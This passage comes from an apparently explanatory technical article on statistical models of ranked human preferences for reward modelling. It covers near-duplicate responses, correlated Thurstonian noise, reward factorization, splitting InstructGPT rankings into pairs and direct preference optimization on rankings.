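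They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted method, it hardly changed the rewards. The weighted method requires a measure of distance between texts and a definition of the space of possible responses. For the main test, they defined that space as a unit cube in the space of text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. This choice is fairly arbitrary, though others gave similar results. They draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in practice.

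### Repairs that keep the softmax

A flexible reward function can only partly solve these problems for the Plackett–Luce model. A large network that reads the text can learn what annotators like on average, including length, and so keep it out of the noise. It cannot remove disagreement between annotators, because it gives each response one reward for everybody. In Debreu's example the rewards are already correct. If every pair is evenly matched, all three weights must be equal, which gives B a probability of 1/3 of ranking first. A network could avoid this by making each reward depend on the other responses in the set, but a response would then have no single reward for the language model to train against.

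Developers can also remove duplicates before annotators see them, which saves reading time. This fully solves the problem for exact copies, and Procaccia and colleagues note that merging the copies' data is enough. For near-copies, there is no natural cut-off for removal. A correlation of 0.5 already raises B's chance of coming first from 0.333 to 0.385, but two responses that similar may still differ enough that a developer wants to know which is better.

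Text similarity can also be misleading. Gul and colleagues argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, so an analyst has to infer it from choices rather than from the options' physical features. Annotators may react in opposite ways to two answers that differ only by a "not". Two jokes with no words in common may also appeal to exactly the same annotators.

Their own model, the attribute rule, builds this idea into Luce's formula. A person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks among the options that have it. If the bus attribute has a value of 3 and the train attribute a value of 2, a person choosing between one bus and the train picks the bus 60% of the time. With three buses, the person still picks the train 40% of the time and picks each bus 20% of the time. An option can also have several attributes, and the rule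 can approximate any random utility model.

Nested logit takes a similar approach by sorting the options into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated Gumbel-type noise. A parameter λ describes how different the members of a nest are. If A and A′ form a nest and all rewards are equal, then

P(B first) = 1/(1 + 2^λ).

At λ = 1 the noise is independent and B ranks first with probability 1/3. As λ approaches 0 the copies become identical and this probability approaches 1/2. The correlation within the nest is 1 − λ², so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.447 and a probability of 0.423, almost the same as with normal noise. Nested logit resolves the problem in Debreu's example and keeps a closed form for the probability that a response ranks first. It no longer gives the Plackett–Luce product for a whole ranking, because A′ is more likely to beat B once A has come first. The analyst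 must also decide which responses belong together. This is manageable for buses and trains, but awkward when every prompt brings new responses that may resemble one another in length, tone or content.

Mixed logit avoids fixed groups by letting the rewards vary between annotators. If z stands for an annotator's tastes, the probability of a ranking is

P(order) = average over z of P_PL(order, given rewards r(z)),

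where P_PL is the Plackett–Luce formula. IIA holds for any one annotator, but not for the population. For example, suppose half the annotators like the style that A and A′ share and give both a reward 2 above B's, while the other half dislike it and give both a reward 2 below. Each pair still splits evenly. B now comes first 42.5% of the time and between the copies 15.0% of the time, again close to the Thurstonian figures for a correlation of 0.8.

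Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. The idea is to scale up the random tastes until the Gumbel noise hardly matters. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the tastes, which can have any joint distribution, including a correlated normal one. In principle, mixed logit can therefore handle near-duplicates as well as a Thurstonian model can.

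Like a Thurstonian factor model, mixed logit requires the analyst to choose which features annotators' tastes vary over and to average over those tastes. The calculation inside the average is simpler, since each value of z needs one softmax product and no grid. For a developer with working Plackett–Luce code, mixed logit is probably the easier way to add correlation. Debreu's objection rules out independent noise when responses are near-copies, but it is not a reason to prefer the normal distribution to a mixture of Gumbel models.

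### Testing IIA

How much this matters depends on how badly IIA fails in real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite Benson and colleagues (2016) as showing that many data sets violate it. Much of the experimental evidence against IIA comes from studies designed to include similar options, so it is good evidence about near-duplicates but weaker evidence about clearly different responses. Xu and colleagues argue that IIA must fail for text in general, because almost any message has equivalent paraphrases. This shows that violations exist, but not that annotators often see two paraphrases in the same set.

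General tests of IIA need a lot of data because a ratio of two choice probabilities is hard to estimate when either one is small. Luce calculated in 1959 that a reliable test would require very large samples. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Seshadri and Ugander on lower bounds for testing IIA. A data set may therefore pass a test of IIA only because it is too small to reveal a violation.

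A test aimed at duplicates can need far fewer rankings. Suppose A, A′ and B are known to be equally good, and the copies A and A′ have a correlation of 0.8. B then takes 43% of first places, while independence predicts 33%. Detecting this difference takes about 200 rankings at a 5% significance level and 80% power. B ranks between the copies in 14% of rankings, while independence again predicts 33%, and detecting this larger difference takes about 40 rankings. Full rankings are therefore considerably more useful here than first choices alone.

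No reward-model data set has 40 rankings of the same three responses for most of its prompts, but a developer could pool prompts. The developer would first pick pairs of responses with nearly the same wording, without looking at the rankings, and then count how often a third response ranked between them. The right benchmark for this count is the fitted Plackett–Luce model's prediction for each set, not one-third. For example, a response that loses to each near-duplicate 75% of the time should rank between them in only 21% of rankings, even if the noise is independent.

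Makur and Singh use pairwise data to test whether a single set of utilities, combined with a given curve such as the logistic or the normal, can explain all the win rates. If annotators compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest average discrepancy that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). With enough comparisons, the test would reject the cyclic preferences in the example by Procaccia and colleagues, but it would not reject Debreu's example, where each response wins half its comparisons however correlated the copies are.

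## What rankings reveal about correlation and pairs do not

Debreu's example survives pairwise tests because, under Thurstone's law, a win rate depends on the covariance matrix only through s, the standard deviation of the difference between two utilities. A beats B with probability

Φ((r_A − r_B)/s).

When the rewards are equal, the fraction is zero, so every covariance matrix predicts 50% for every pair. The correlations could not be estimated even from a million comparisons.

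Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more items, even when the rewards are unequal, infinitely many combinations of rewards and covariances give the same win rate for every pair. This is plausible, since three responses have only three pairwise win rates and the unrestricted Thurstonian model has four parameters.

The running example can show two such models side by side. With independent normal noise of equal variance, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, and A beats C 89% of the time. In a second model, the difference between B and C is twice as noisy as the difference between A and B, and the difference between A and C is 1.5 times as noisy. (Independent noise cannot produce this pattern, so some of the noise terms must be correlated.) If the reward gap between B and C is also twice the gap between A and B, each gap keeps the same ratio to its noise, and all three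 win rates stay the same. The probabilities of the rankings do not:

| Ranking | Independent noise, equal gaps | Correlated noise, unequal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.483 | 0.468 |
| A, C, B | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| B, A, C | 0.203 | 0.254 |
| B, C, A | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| C, A, B | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.023 | 0.009 |

About 100 rankings of the three responses would usually be enough to tell the two models apart, but no number of separate pairwise comparisons would be. Pairwise comparisons cannot even determine the rewards, since B's reward is halfway between those of A and C in one model and much closer to A's in the other.

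Separately collected win rates do not reveal correlation, but pairwise comparisons can when the same person makes several of them. In many psychological experiments, each person compares every pair, and *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) shows how to estimate a correlation matrix from such data. The information comes from which answers the same person gives together. If a consistent annotator compares all three pairs of three responses, the comparisons give a ranking. A data set that records who made each comparison may therefore contain information about correlation that an anonymous one has lost, provided the same person's comparisons overlap.

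### Six slices of a plane

Rankings of three responses determine the rewards and the covariance matrix, up to location and scale. The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues is geometric. An annotator's utilities for three responses are the coordinates of a point, but only the differences between them affect the ranking. Subtracting the average utility from each coordinate therefore preserves the ranking and places every point in the same plane.

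Three lines cross at the centre of this plane, each marking where two responses are tied (A and B, B and C, or A and C). The lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each order. The reactions of many annotators form a bell-shaped cloud. Its centre depends on the rewards, and its elliptical outline depends on the covariance matrix. The probability of an order is the share of the cloud that falls in its slice.

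A win rate gives the share of the cloud on one side of one line. This fixes the distance from the cloud's centre to that line, in standard deviations, but many ellipses fit the same three distances. The right one can be found by stretching the plane until the cloud is round, which changes the angles between the lines but not the share of the cloud in any slice. With the distances fixed, the share in the region on the far side of any two lines from the centre increases steadily as the angle between them widens, so only one angle matches the observed frequency. The lines crossed at 60 degrees in the original plane, so the new angles show how much the plane was stretched and in which direction. Reversing the stretch recovers the ellipse and its centre.

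When the rewards are equal, the cloud is centred where the lines cross, so each slice's share is its angle divided by 360 degrees. Independent noise with equal variances gives six slices of 60 degrees. If two of the responses are near-copies with a correlation of 0.8, the two slices in which the third response falls between them narrow to 26 degrees each, and the other four widen to 77 degrees each.

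With more than three items, each set of three gives a covariance matrix in its own units. The matrices for {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} both give the variance of the difference between A and B, so an analyst can rescale one to match the other. Repeating this puts all the matrices on a common scale.

The paper describes its data as best-of-three choices, but its proof also uses pairwise win rates, combining the two to get ranking probabilities. If annotators only named their favourite of the same three responses, the data would have two free frequencies, too few to identify four parameters. A ranking of the three responses gives both the favourite and the winner of each pair.

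Cherapanamjeri and colleagues present these as the first identifiability results for the correlated model. That claim seems too strong, because Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of thurstonian ranking models* had already grouped together the covariance matrices that rankings cannot distinguish. The main advance is more likely the estimator and its guarantees.

"Up to location" also covers shared moods, which shift every reward equally and so leave the order unchanged. Suppose two near-copies have a correlation of 0.8 and neither is correlated with B. Under a formula from Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, correlations of 0.9 between the copies and 0.5 between each copy and B fit the rankings equally well if all the reward gaps shrink by 29%. Rankings therefore show only that some responses are more strongly correlated than others, and a fitted correlation of zero has no meaning on its own.

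### How many rankings it takes

For n items, the estimator that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues propose recovers every reward and covariance to within ε, with high probability, if the number of three-item rankings is at least of order

n² / (ε² γ²⁴),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest probability of any order of any three items. It can be at most 1/6, so the factor 1/γ²⁴ is at least 5 × 10¹⁸. Nobody could plan a study with this bound, and the large power probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The dependence on n and ε is more useful. Doubling the number of items, or halving the permitted error, requires about four times as many rankings.

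A second theorem shows that no estimator can improve on this dependence, because each pair of items must appear together often enough to estimate its covariance. Suppose the average variance is 1 and an analyst wants 95% confidence that every estimated covariance is within 0.0125 of the true value. Each pair must then appear in at least 300 of the three-item rankings. Nine responses have 36 pairs and each ranking covers three, so the study needs at least 3,600 rankings. If annotators ranked all nine responses each time, the same argument would still require about 300 rankings.

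Less precise estimates are enough for most purposes. Suppose A, A′ and B are known to have equal rewards and variances, and only the correlation between A and A′ is unknown. If its true value is zero, the standard error of its estimate from N rankings is about 2.6/√N, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 660 rankings of the same three texts.

### Results on sushi, films and jokes

To test whether correlations improve predictions, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues sampled six items that a person had judged. They used each model to predict, from the person's ranking of four items, which of the other two the person preferred. In a model with independent noise, such as the logit (the Plackett–Luce model's rule for choosing one item), the ranking doesn't affect the prediction, because the model treats reactions to different items as unrelated. A correlated model can use the ranking to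 infer the person's tastes.

The first tests used artificial data from Thurstonian models with known parameters. The table gives median accuracy for the logit and for correlated normal models ("probit") fitted to pairs or to triples.

| Rewards | True covariances | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None, equal variances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
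| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Unequal | None, equal variances | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Unequal | All +1 or −1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unequal | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the items fall into two groups, and anyone who likes one group more than average likes the other less than average. The model fitted to triples learns this pattern, while the model fitted to pairs does no better than chance. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because two items from the same group have equal utilities and their order is random.

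The rows with unequal rewards qualify the theorem by showing that pairs can rule out many covariance matrices, even though they don't determine a single one. When the camps have unequal rewards, two items from the same camp always finish in the same order, and the win rates reveal this. In the fourth row, the data had no correlation, but the probit fitted to pairs estimated some anyway and did four percentage points worse than the plain logit. Its estimated correlations also depended on the starting values of the fit. An analyst who has only separate pairs is probably better off assuming independent noise.

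The gains were much smaller on data from real people. In a survey about ten kinds of sushi, the only data set where everybody ranked every item, the logit was right 66% of the time, the probit fitted to pairs 65% and the probit fitted to triples 68%. In a second sushi data set, the logit and the probit fitted to triples tied at 67%.

The other tests used ratings of jokes and of films from Netflix and MovieLens, converted to rankings. In 12 of 13 versions of these data, the probit fitted to triples and the logit had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point, between 57% and 62%. In the other version, the probit fitted to triples was one point lower. The probit fitted to pairs was one to five points worse than the logit.

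The film model learned sensible correlations, such as 0.57 between the two parts of *Kill Bill* and −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*. But most films have no sequel among the four that a person ranked, so strong correlations seldom help. The researchers also put films with equal ratings in random order, which lowers the accuracy any model can reach and hides part of any advantage. The sushi rankings had no such ties and are probably a better guide to annotators' rankings, although a gain of two points is modest.

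Correlations matter more when the task is to choose a set of options. If two options have equal rewards r and the difference between their utilities has standard deviation s, the better of the two has an average utility of r + 0.40s. With noise of variance 1, the second option therefore adds 0.56 if the noise is independent, but only 0.25 if the correlation is 0.8.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the sushi models to pick menus on this principle. Every model chose fatty tuna for a menu of one. For a menu of two, the logit added ordinary tuna, while the probit fitted to triples combined sea urchin with one kind of tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, and its fans tend to like tuna less than other people do, so this menu included the favourite of more people in the test group. Selecting two drafts for a chatbot to offer is the same problem, and a model with independent noise may well pick two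 that please the same users.

### Covariances for texts that few people rank

Few people ever judge the same language-model response, whereas thousands can rank the same ten kinds of sushi. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, which it describes as the first preference data set in which several annotators judge the same prompts. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is more than is usual in the field. But with ten rankings of three responses, the correlation in the earlier calculation would have a standard error of 0.8, too large to be useful when the correlation must lie between −1 and 1.

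The covariances must therefore depend on features of the texts, as in the factor model. If φᵢ lists several features of response i, such as its length and formality, one suitable form is

Cov(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = φᵢᵀ Ω φⱼ, with independent noise added when i = j.

The matrix Ω describes how much the feature weights vary and is the same for every prompt. With ten features it has 55 distinct entries, however many responses the data contain. Pooling rankings across prompts greatly improves precision. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contained one trio like A, A′ and B, the standard error of a correlation common to all the trios would be about 0.014.

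Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried something similar with films. They embedded descriptions of the films and trained a linear network to produce the covariance matrix from the embeddings. In all six tests, the median accuracy equalled the logit's to two decimal places. This is discouraging, but it is a weak test for language models, because a film's description is a poor substitute for the film, whereas an annotator reads the same text that the network receives.

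A simpler approach makes only the variance depend on the text. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each response, with no correlation between responses. Comparisons alone do not fix the location and scale of the utilities, so the paper adds two labels per response, one for whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

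Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four data sets with divided opinions. Their labels come from other reward models or from scores by judges, including language models, so the fitted variance may partly reflect properties of those scores rather than how much people disagree. An analyst also cannot estimate a covariance from labels for single responses unless the same person labels several responses and the analyst keeps those labels grouped by person.

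### Similar texts and differing annotators

The formula with Ω can describe two processes. In one, annotators have lasting tastes, such as liking long answers for every prompt, and Ω measures how much these tastes vary across the population. In the other, an annotator reacts similarly to similar responses on a particular occasion. An annotator who misreads a question, for example, will misjudge similar answers to it in similar ways but will not carry the mistake over to the next prompt. Both processes make the utilities of similar responses rise and fall together within one ranking, but only lasting tastes also connect an annotator's rankings for different prompts.

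Models of lasting tastes have become common under the name "reward factorization". *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) model user u's reward as w_u · φ(text), where φ contains reward functions shared by all users and w_u contains the user's own weights. If Ω is the covariance matrix of the weights across users, this gives the formula above. With Gumbel noise, the model is a mixed logit whose features the network learns.

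Anonymous pairs are as uninformative about such tastes as they are about Σ. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half −β. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about the features. Three options can separate the two cases. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 for people who like length, and the reverse for the rest. Only 12% would choose the medium response as their favourite, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. The paper uses a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, provided that rewards are linear in known features, the features vary enough and there are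 enough people.

An even split can also arise when people have no preference but have to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous binary choices cannot distinguish this from lasting differences between people, so it also considers data in which annotators may abstain.

Reward factorization avoids some of these difficulties by recording who made each choice, but it needs many choices per person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in PRISM, a data set of people's conversations with language models, average only 5.7 conversations each. Its method gives each user a probability distribution over tastes instead of a single estimate, and uses information from other users. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks,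 including PRISM.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report a less encouraging result. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then test whether the personal part helps predict new choices. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Neither loosening the penalty on the personal parts nor keeping only the users with the most data made a difference. For new users with five comparisons each, estimating personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They also report that a bug in the preprocessing code inflated the accuracies published in *LoRe*.

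This null result could mean that the method is too weak to find personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on artificial data with planted tastes. Predictions from a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than predictions from another user's in that data, whereas the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM texts' embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong tastes even with PRISM's few comparisons per user.

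It could still miss weak tastes, or tastes for features that the embeddings barely represent. The embeddings came from a finished reward model trained to predict shared preferences, so they may have lost some of what people disagree about. Lee and colleagues retrained their whole network, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. But the test in which users swap weights is more direct evidence about personal taste. It suggests that lasting tastes, at least those that current reward models can detect, explain little of the disagreement in these two data sets.

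This does not rule out correlation within a single ranking, because reactions that last for only one prompt would not show up in a user's other choices. None of these models fits a full covariance function to people's rankings of language-model responses, so the size of that correlation is still unknown. A developer with rankings of four or more responses could measure it by adapting the sushi test. The developer would give the model an annotator's order of some responses and have it predict the order of the rest, with and without the covariance function. If the annotator's rankings for other prompts improved the predictions as much as the current one did, lasting tastes would be the likely cause of the correlation. If only the current ranking helped, the cause would have to be specific to the prompt.

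The correlation might come from the reward network's errors rather than from noise. Suppose everyone prefers long answers to requests for recipes and short answers to questions of fact, but the network has learned only an average preference for length. Its errors would then raise or lower the scores of all the long responses to a prompt together, and a model with a covariance function would attribute this to disagreement between annotators. With one ranking per prompt, the two explanations fit equally well. Ten annotators per prompt are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for each set of responses, but they are enough to show whether people mostly disagree with one another or mostly agree on rankings that differ from the network's.

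## Fitting whole rankings or the pairs inside them

InstructGPT's annotators produced whole rankings, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the pairs inside them. This method, pair splitting, turns a ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 comparisons, and the training loss treats each one as a separate judgement. It avoids the Thurstonian integral but discards the pattern across comparisons that an analyst could use to estimate the covariance matrix of the noise. It therefore suits a developer who is willing to assume independent noise, though that developer still has to consider how much precision splitting loses.

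### InstructGPT's loss

Number the responses from best to worst in the annotator's order, and let Λ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) be the logistic curve. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for one prompt is the average over all pairs,

loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ log Λ(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

They first shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one data set, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They attribute the overfitting to the high correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. A response in a set of nine takes part in eight comparisons, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can update the network eight times on the same response. Repeated passes over the data also made the reward model overfit, which supports this explanation. They then put all of a prompt's comparisons into the same training step, so that each response contributes to one update,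 and validation accuracy improved greatly.

The change also saves computation. Scoring nine responses together takes nine passes through the reward model, whereas scoring their 36 pairs separately would take 72 (Ouyang and colleagues count 36, one per pair). Once the nine rewards are available together, the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole order takes no more computation than the pairwise loss, which removes the computational reason to prefer pairs to Plackett–Luce.

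### Why the wrong likelihood gives the right rewards

For the order "A, B, C" in the running example, the three pairwise probabilities are 0.752, 0.752 and 0.902. Their product is 0.510, while the Plackett–Luce probability of the order is 0.523. The product is not a probability for rankings, because the products for the six possible orders sum to only 0.889. The remaining 0.111 is the probability that independent comparisons would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. With nine equally good responses, the products for all 362,880 possible orders sum to about five millionths.

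Pair splitting nevertheless recovers the correct rewards if the Plackett–Luce model is true and there are enough rankings. Under that model, A finishes above B with probability Λ(r_A − r_B), whatever else is in the set. Each term of the loss is therefore a correct likelihood for its own pair, so the true rewards optimise the expected value of every term and of their sum. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, call this pairwise objective a quasi-likelihood and interpret the fit as matching ranks. When each response has its own reward, the fit makes each response's expected number of wins equal to its observed number, which is the same as matching its average rank.

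The pairwise loss also assumes less than the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Gumbel noise and its mirror image give the same probability for every pair, so a developer who splits rankings into pairs doesn't have to decide whether annotators rank from the best response down or from the worst up. Splitting can also be more accurate when responses are near-copies. In the earlier example with two messages of a popular kind and one of another, 60% of people preferred the popular kind, but a Plackett–Luce fit to their whole rankings put the figure at 67%. Fitting the pairs inside the same rankings gives exactly 60%, because the popular kind wins 60% of the mixed pairs and each copy wins half the comparisons between the two. The copies still count twice, which makes the fit overconfident but doesn't shift the estimate in this example.

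### The normal curve in place of the logistic

The same argument works for any random utility model, since A finishes above B exactly when its utility is higher. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one gives a Thurstonian loss for each pair,

−log Φ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Common machine-learning software can evaluate this directly. The analyst has to supply every sᵢⱼ, however, because pairwise win rates do not determine the covariance matrix. In practice this means setting them all equal, as in Case V.

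With equal sᵢⱼ, the two losses differ mainly in how they treat surprising results. Suppose the model's rewards put one response 5 above another and the annotator reverses them. The gradient with respect to the gap then has magnitude 0.99 under the logistic loss and 1.69 under the normal loss with noise of the same variance. For a gap of 10, the magnitudes are 1.00 and 3.13. A few careless or mistaken labels can therefore distort the fit more under the normal loss, which is a practical reason to keep the logistic loss if the data are not clean.

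Statisticians studied such methods, called rank-breaking, before reward models existed. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, broke full rankings into pairs and chose Plackett–Luce parameters to satisfy equations based on the pairwise counts. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, extended the idea to other noise distributions, mainly because rank-breaking can be much faster than maximum likelihood.

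An analyst who breaks rankings into pairs can keep only some of the pairs, but the choice can bias the result. Suppose the analyst keeps only pairs of neighbours in each ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, A is directly above C in 37.9% of the rankings in the running example, and C is directly above A in 7.9%. From these pairs alone, the analyst would estimate that A beats C 83% of the time, but the correct figure is 90%. A and C are neighbours more often when the annotator has reacted unusually to one of them, so keeping only neighbours over-represents rankings that place C above A.

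In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) worked out which selections of pairs are safe. For Plackett–Luce, an analyst may compare the response in any position with all those below it, and may weight the positions differently. For example, comparing only the winner with the others is safe because A comes first 3.03 times as often as B, which is the ratio of their Plackett–Luce weights.

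For symmetric noise, such as normal noise, the analyst must use all pairs and weight them equally. In the running example with normal noise, keeping only the winner's comparisons would make B appear to beat C 79% of the time, when the correct figure is 73%. Zhao and Xia also proved that the pairwise log-likelihood for normal noise has a single maximum, provided the comparisons connect all the items. On simulated rankings, their equally weighted version was faster and more accurate than the 2014 method.

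### How much precision splitting costs

When the Plackett–Luce model is correct, maximum likelihood on whole rankings gives the most precise estimates in large samples, so splitting rankings into pairs must lose some precision. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true rewards when rewards are linear in known features, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. Their finite-sample bounds seem to favour splitting, because the bound for the full likelihood grows with K², where K is the number of responses ranked, and the bound for pairs does not. They attribute this to a loose analysis, and their simulation supports that explanation. With three random features, sets of four or nine responses and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the sample grew, especially with nine responses.

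The size of the loss is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good. A stage of the Plackett–Luce model with m responses left contributes information of 1 − 1/m in total. Adding the stages from m = K down to m = 2 gives K − H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. By symmetry the K − 1 free rewards share this equally, so each has information (K − H)/(K − 1) and variance

(K − 1)/(K − H).

For pair splitting, the variance depends on how much the gradient fluctuates from one ranking to the next, and on how sharply the loss curves. A response's gradient is its number of wins minus (K − 1)/2, which varies as much as a random rank does, by (K² − 1)/12. Adding this over K responses and sharing it among K − 1 free rewards gives K(K + 1)/12. Each pair adds 1/4 to the curvature for both its members, and the same sharing gives K/4. Dividing the fluctuation by the square of the curvature gives

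4(K + 1)/(3K).

If the pairs were independent, the fluctuation would equal the curvature and the variance would be 4/K. Ordinary logistic regression software treats the pairs as independent, so the variance it reports is too small by a factor of (K + 1)/3.

The table gives the variances for one ranking. With N rankings of the same responses, the variance of the estimated difference between two rewards is twice the tabulated value, divided by N. The last column repeats the efficiency calculation for independent normal noise, comparing pair splitting with the full Thurstonian likelihood.

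| Responses | Variance, full Plackett–Luce | Variance, pairs | Variance if pairs were independent | Efficiency of pairs, Gumbel noise | Efficiency of pairs, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 96% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 91% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 88% | 98.9% |

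An efficiency of 88% means that 33,000 split rankings of nine responses are as informative as about 29,000 rankings fitted whole. With four responses, the equivalent is about 31,000. These losses are modest and do not depend much on the rewards being equal. In the running example, where the gaps are large, splitting keeps 91% of the efficiency for the gap between B and C, 95% for A and C, and more than 99% for A and B.

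With normal noise, splitting rankings into pairs loses almost nothing. For nine equally good responses, the Plackett–Luce gradient is 0.89 for the first place and 0.76 for the second, but −0.83 for the eighth and −1.83 for the ninth, so the order of the bottom two affects the fit eight times as much as the order of the top two. Pair splitting spaces the nine places evenly, from 4 down to −4. The full Thurstonian gradient is symmetric and nearly evenly spaced (exactly so for three responses), so splitting reproduces it closely. A developer who is willing to assume independent normal noise therefore has little reason to compute the Thurstonian integral, at least when the responses are of similar quality, unless they also want to estimate correlations.

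The understated variance is more serious than the lost efficiency. For nine responses, ordinary software would report standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.83. The error doesn't affect the fitted rewards, so a developer who uses only those may never notice it. It matters for methods that use uncertainty estimates, such as choosing which prompts to send to annotators next, or the pessimistic training that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which penalizes responses whose rewards are poorly determined. The bounds in their paper avoid the problem by counting rankings rather than pairs. An analyst can do the same by treating each ranking as one observation when computing standard errors.

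By the same arithmetic, the 36 comparisons inside a ranking of nine are worth 10.8 independent comparisons if the analyst splits them, and 2(K − H) = 12.3 with the full likelihood. The six inside a ranking of four are worth 3.6 and 3.8, respectively. Even so, an annotator who ranks nine texts provides 2.7 times as much information per text read as one who compares two. Shared tastes and fatigue would reduce this advantage. Zhu and colleagues cite Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

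InstructGPT's loss has another drawback that seems to have attracted less attention. Because it averages over pairs, it gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking contains about three times as much information. Suppose half the prompts have four responses and half have nine, and the reward is a small coefficient times a feature that varies independently between responses. The averaged loss then has only 67% of the efficiency of the full likelihood. Summing the pairwise losses instead raises this to 84%, and dividing each prompt's sum by K + 1, where K is its number of responses, raises it to 89%, the most that weighting by length can achieve. In this example, averaging therefore loses more efficiency than splitting the rankings into pairs. Equal weights would be easier to defend if annotators' noise were strongly correlated within a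 prompt, since long rankings would then contain less extra information.

### Direct preference optimization on rankings

A developer can also train the language model on rankings directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective: make the average reward high, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to a certain prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, the best possible model is

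π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every response the annotator ranked. At each stage of the Plackett–Luce formula, adding this constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. This leaves the ordinary ranking likelihood, with β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] in place of each reward. We can train the language model to maximise this likelihood, just as we would train a reward model. With two responses, this is the usual pairwise form of direct preference optimization (DPO).

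The constant β log Z also cancels in Thurstonian models, which use normal rather than Gumbel noise, because their ranking probabilities depend on the rewards only through their differences. This holds for any covariance matrix that does not itself depend on Z. A developer could use DPO with the pairwise loss for normal noise, or with one of the approximations to the full integral. In Case V, the noise variance would need no separate setting, because multiplying the noise's standard deviation by some factor has the same effect on the loss as dividing β by that factor.

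β determines how far the language model has to move from the reference model. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 1.11 between A and B requires a gap of 11.1 between their log-probability ratios. The trained model's odds of producing A rather than B must then be about 66,000 times the reference model's. For texts of 200 words, this is an average change of less than 6% per word.

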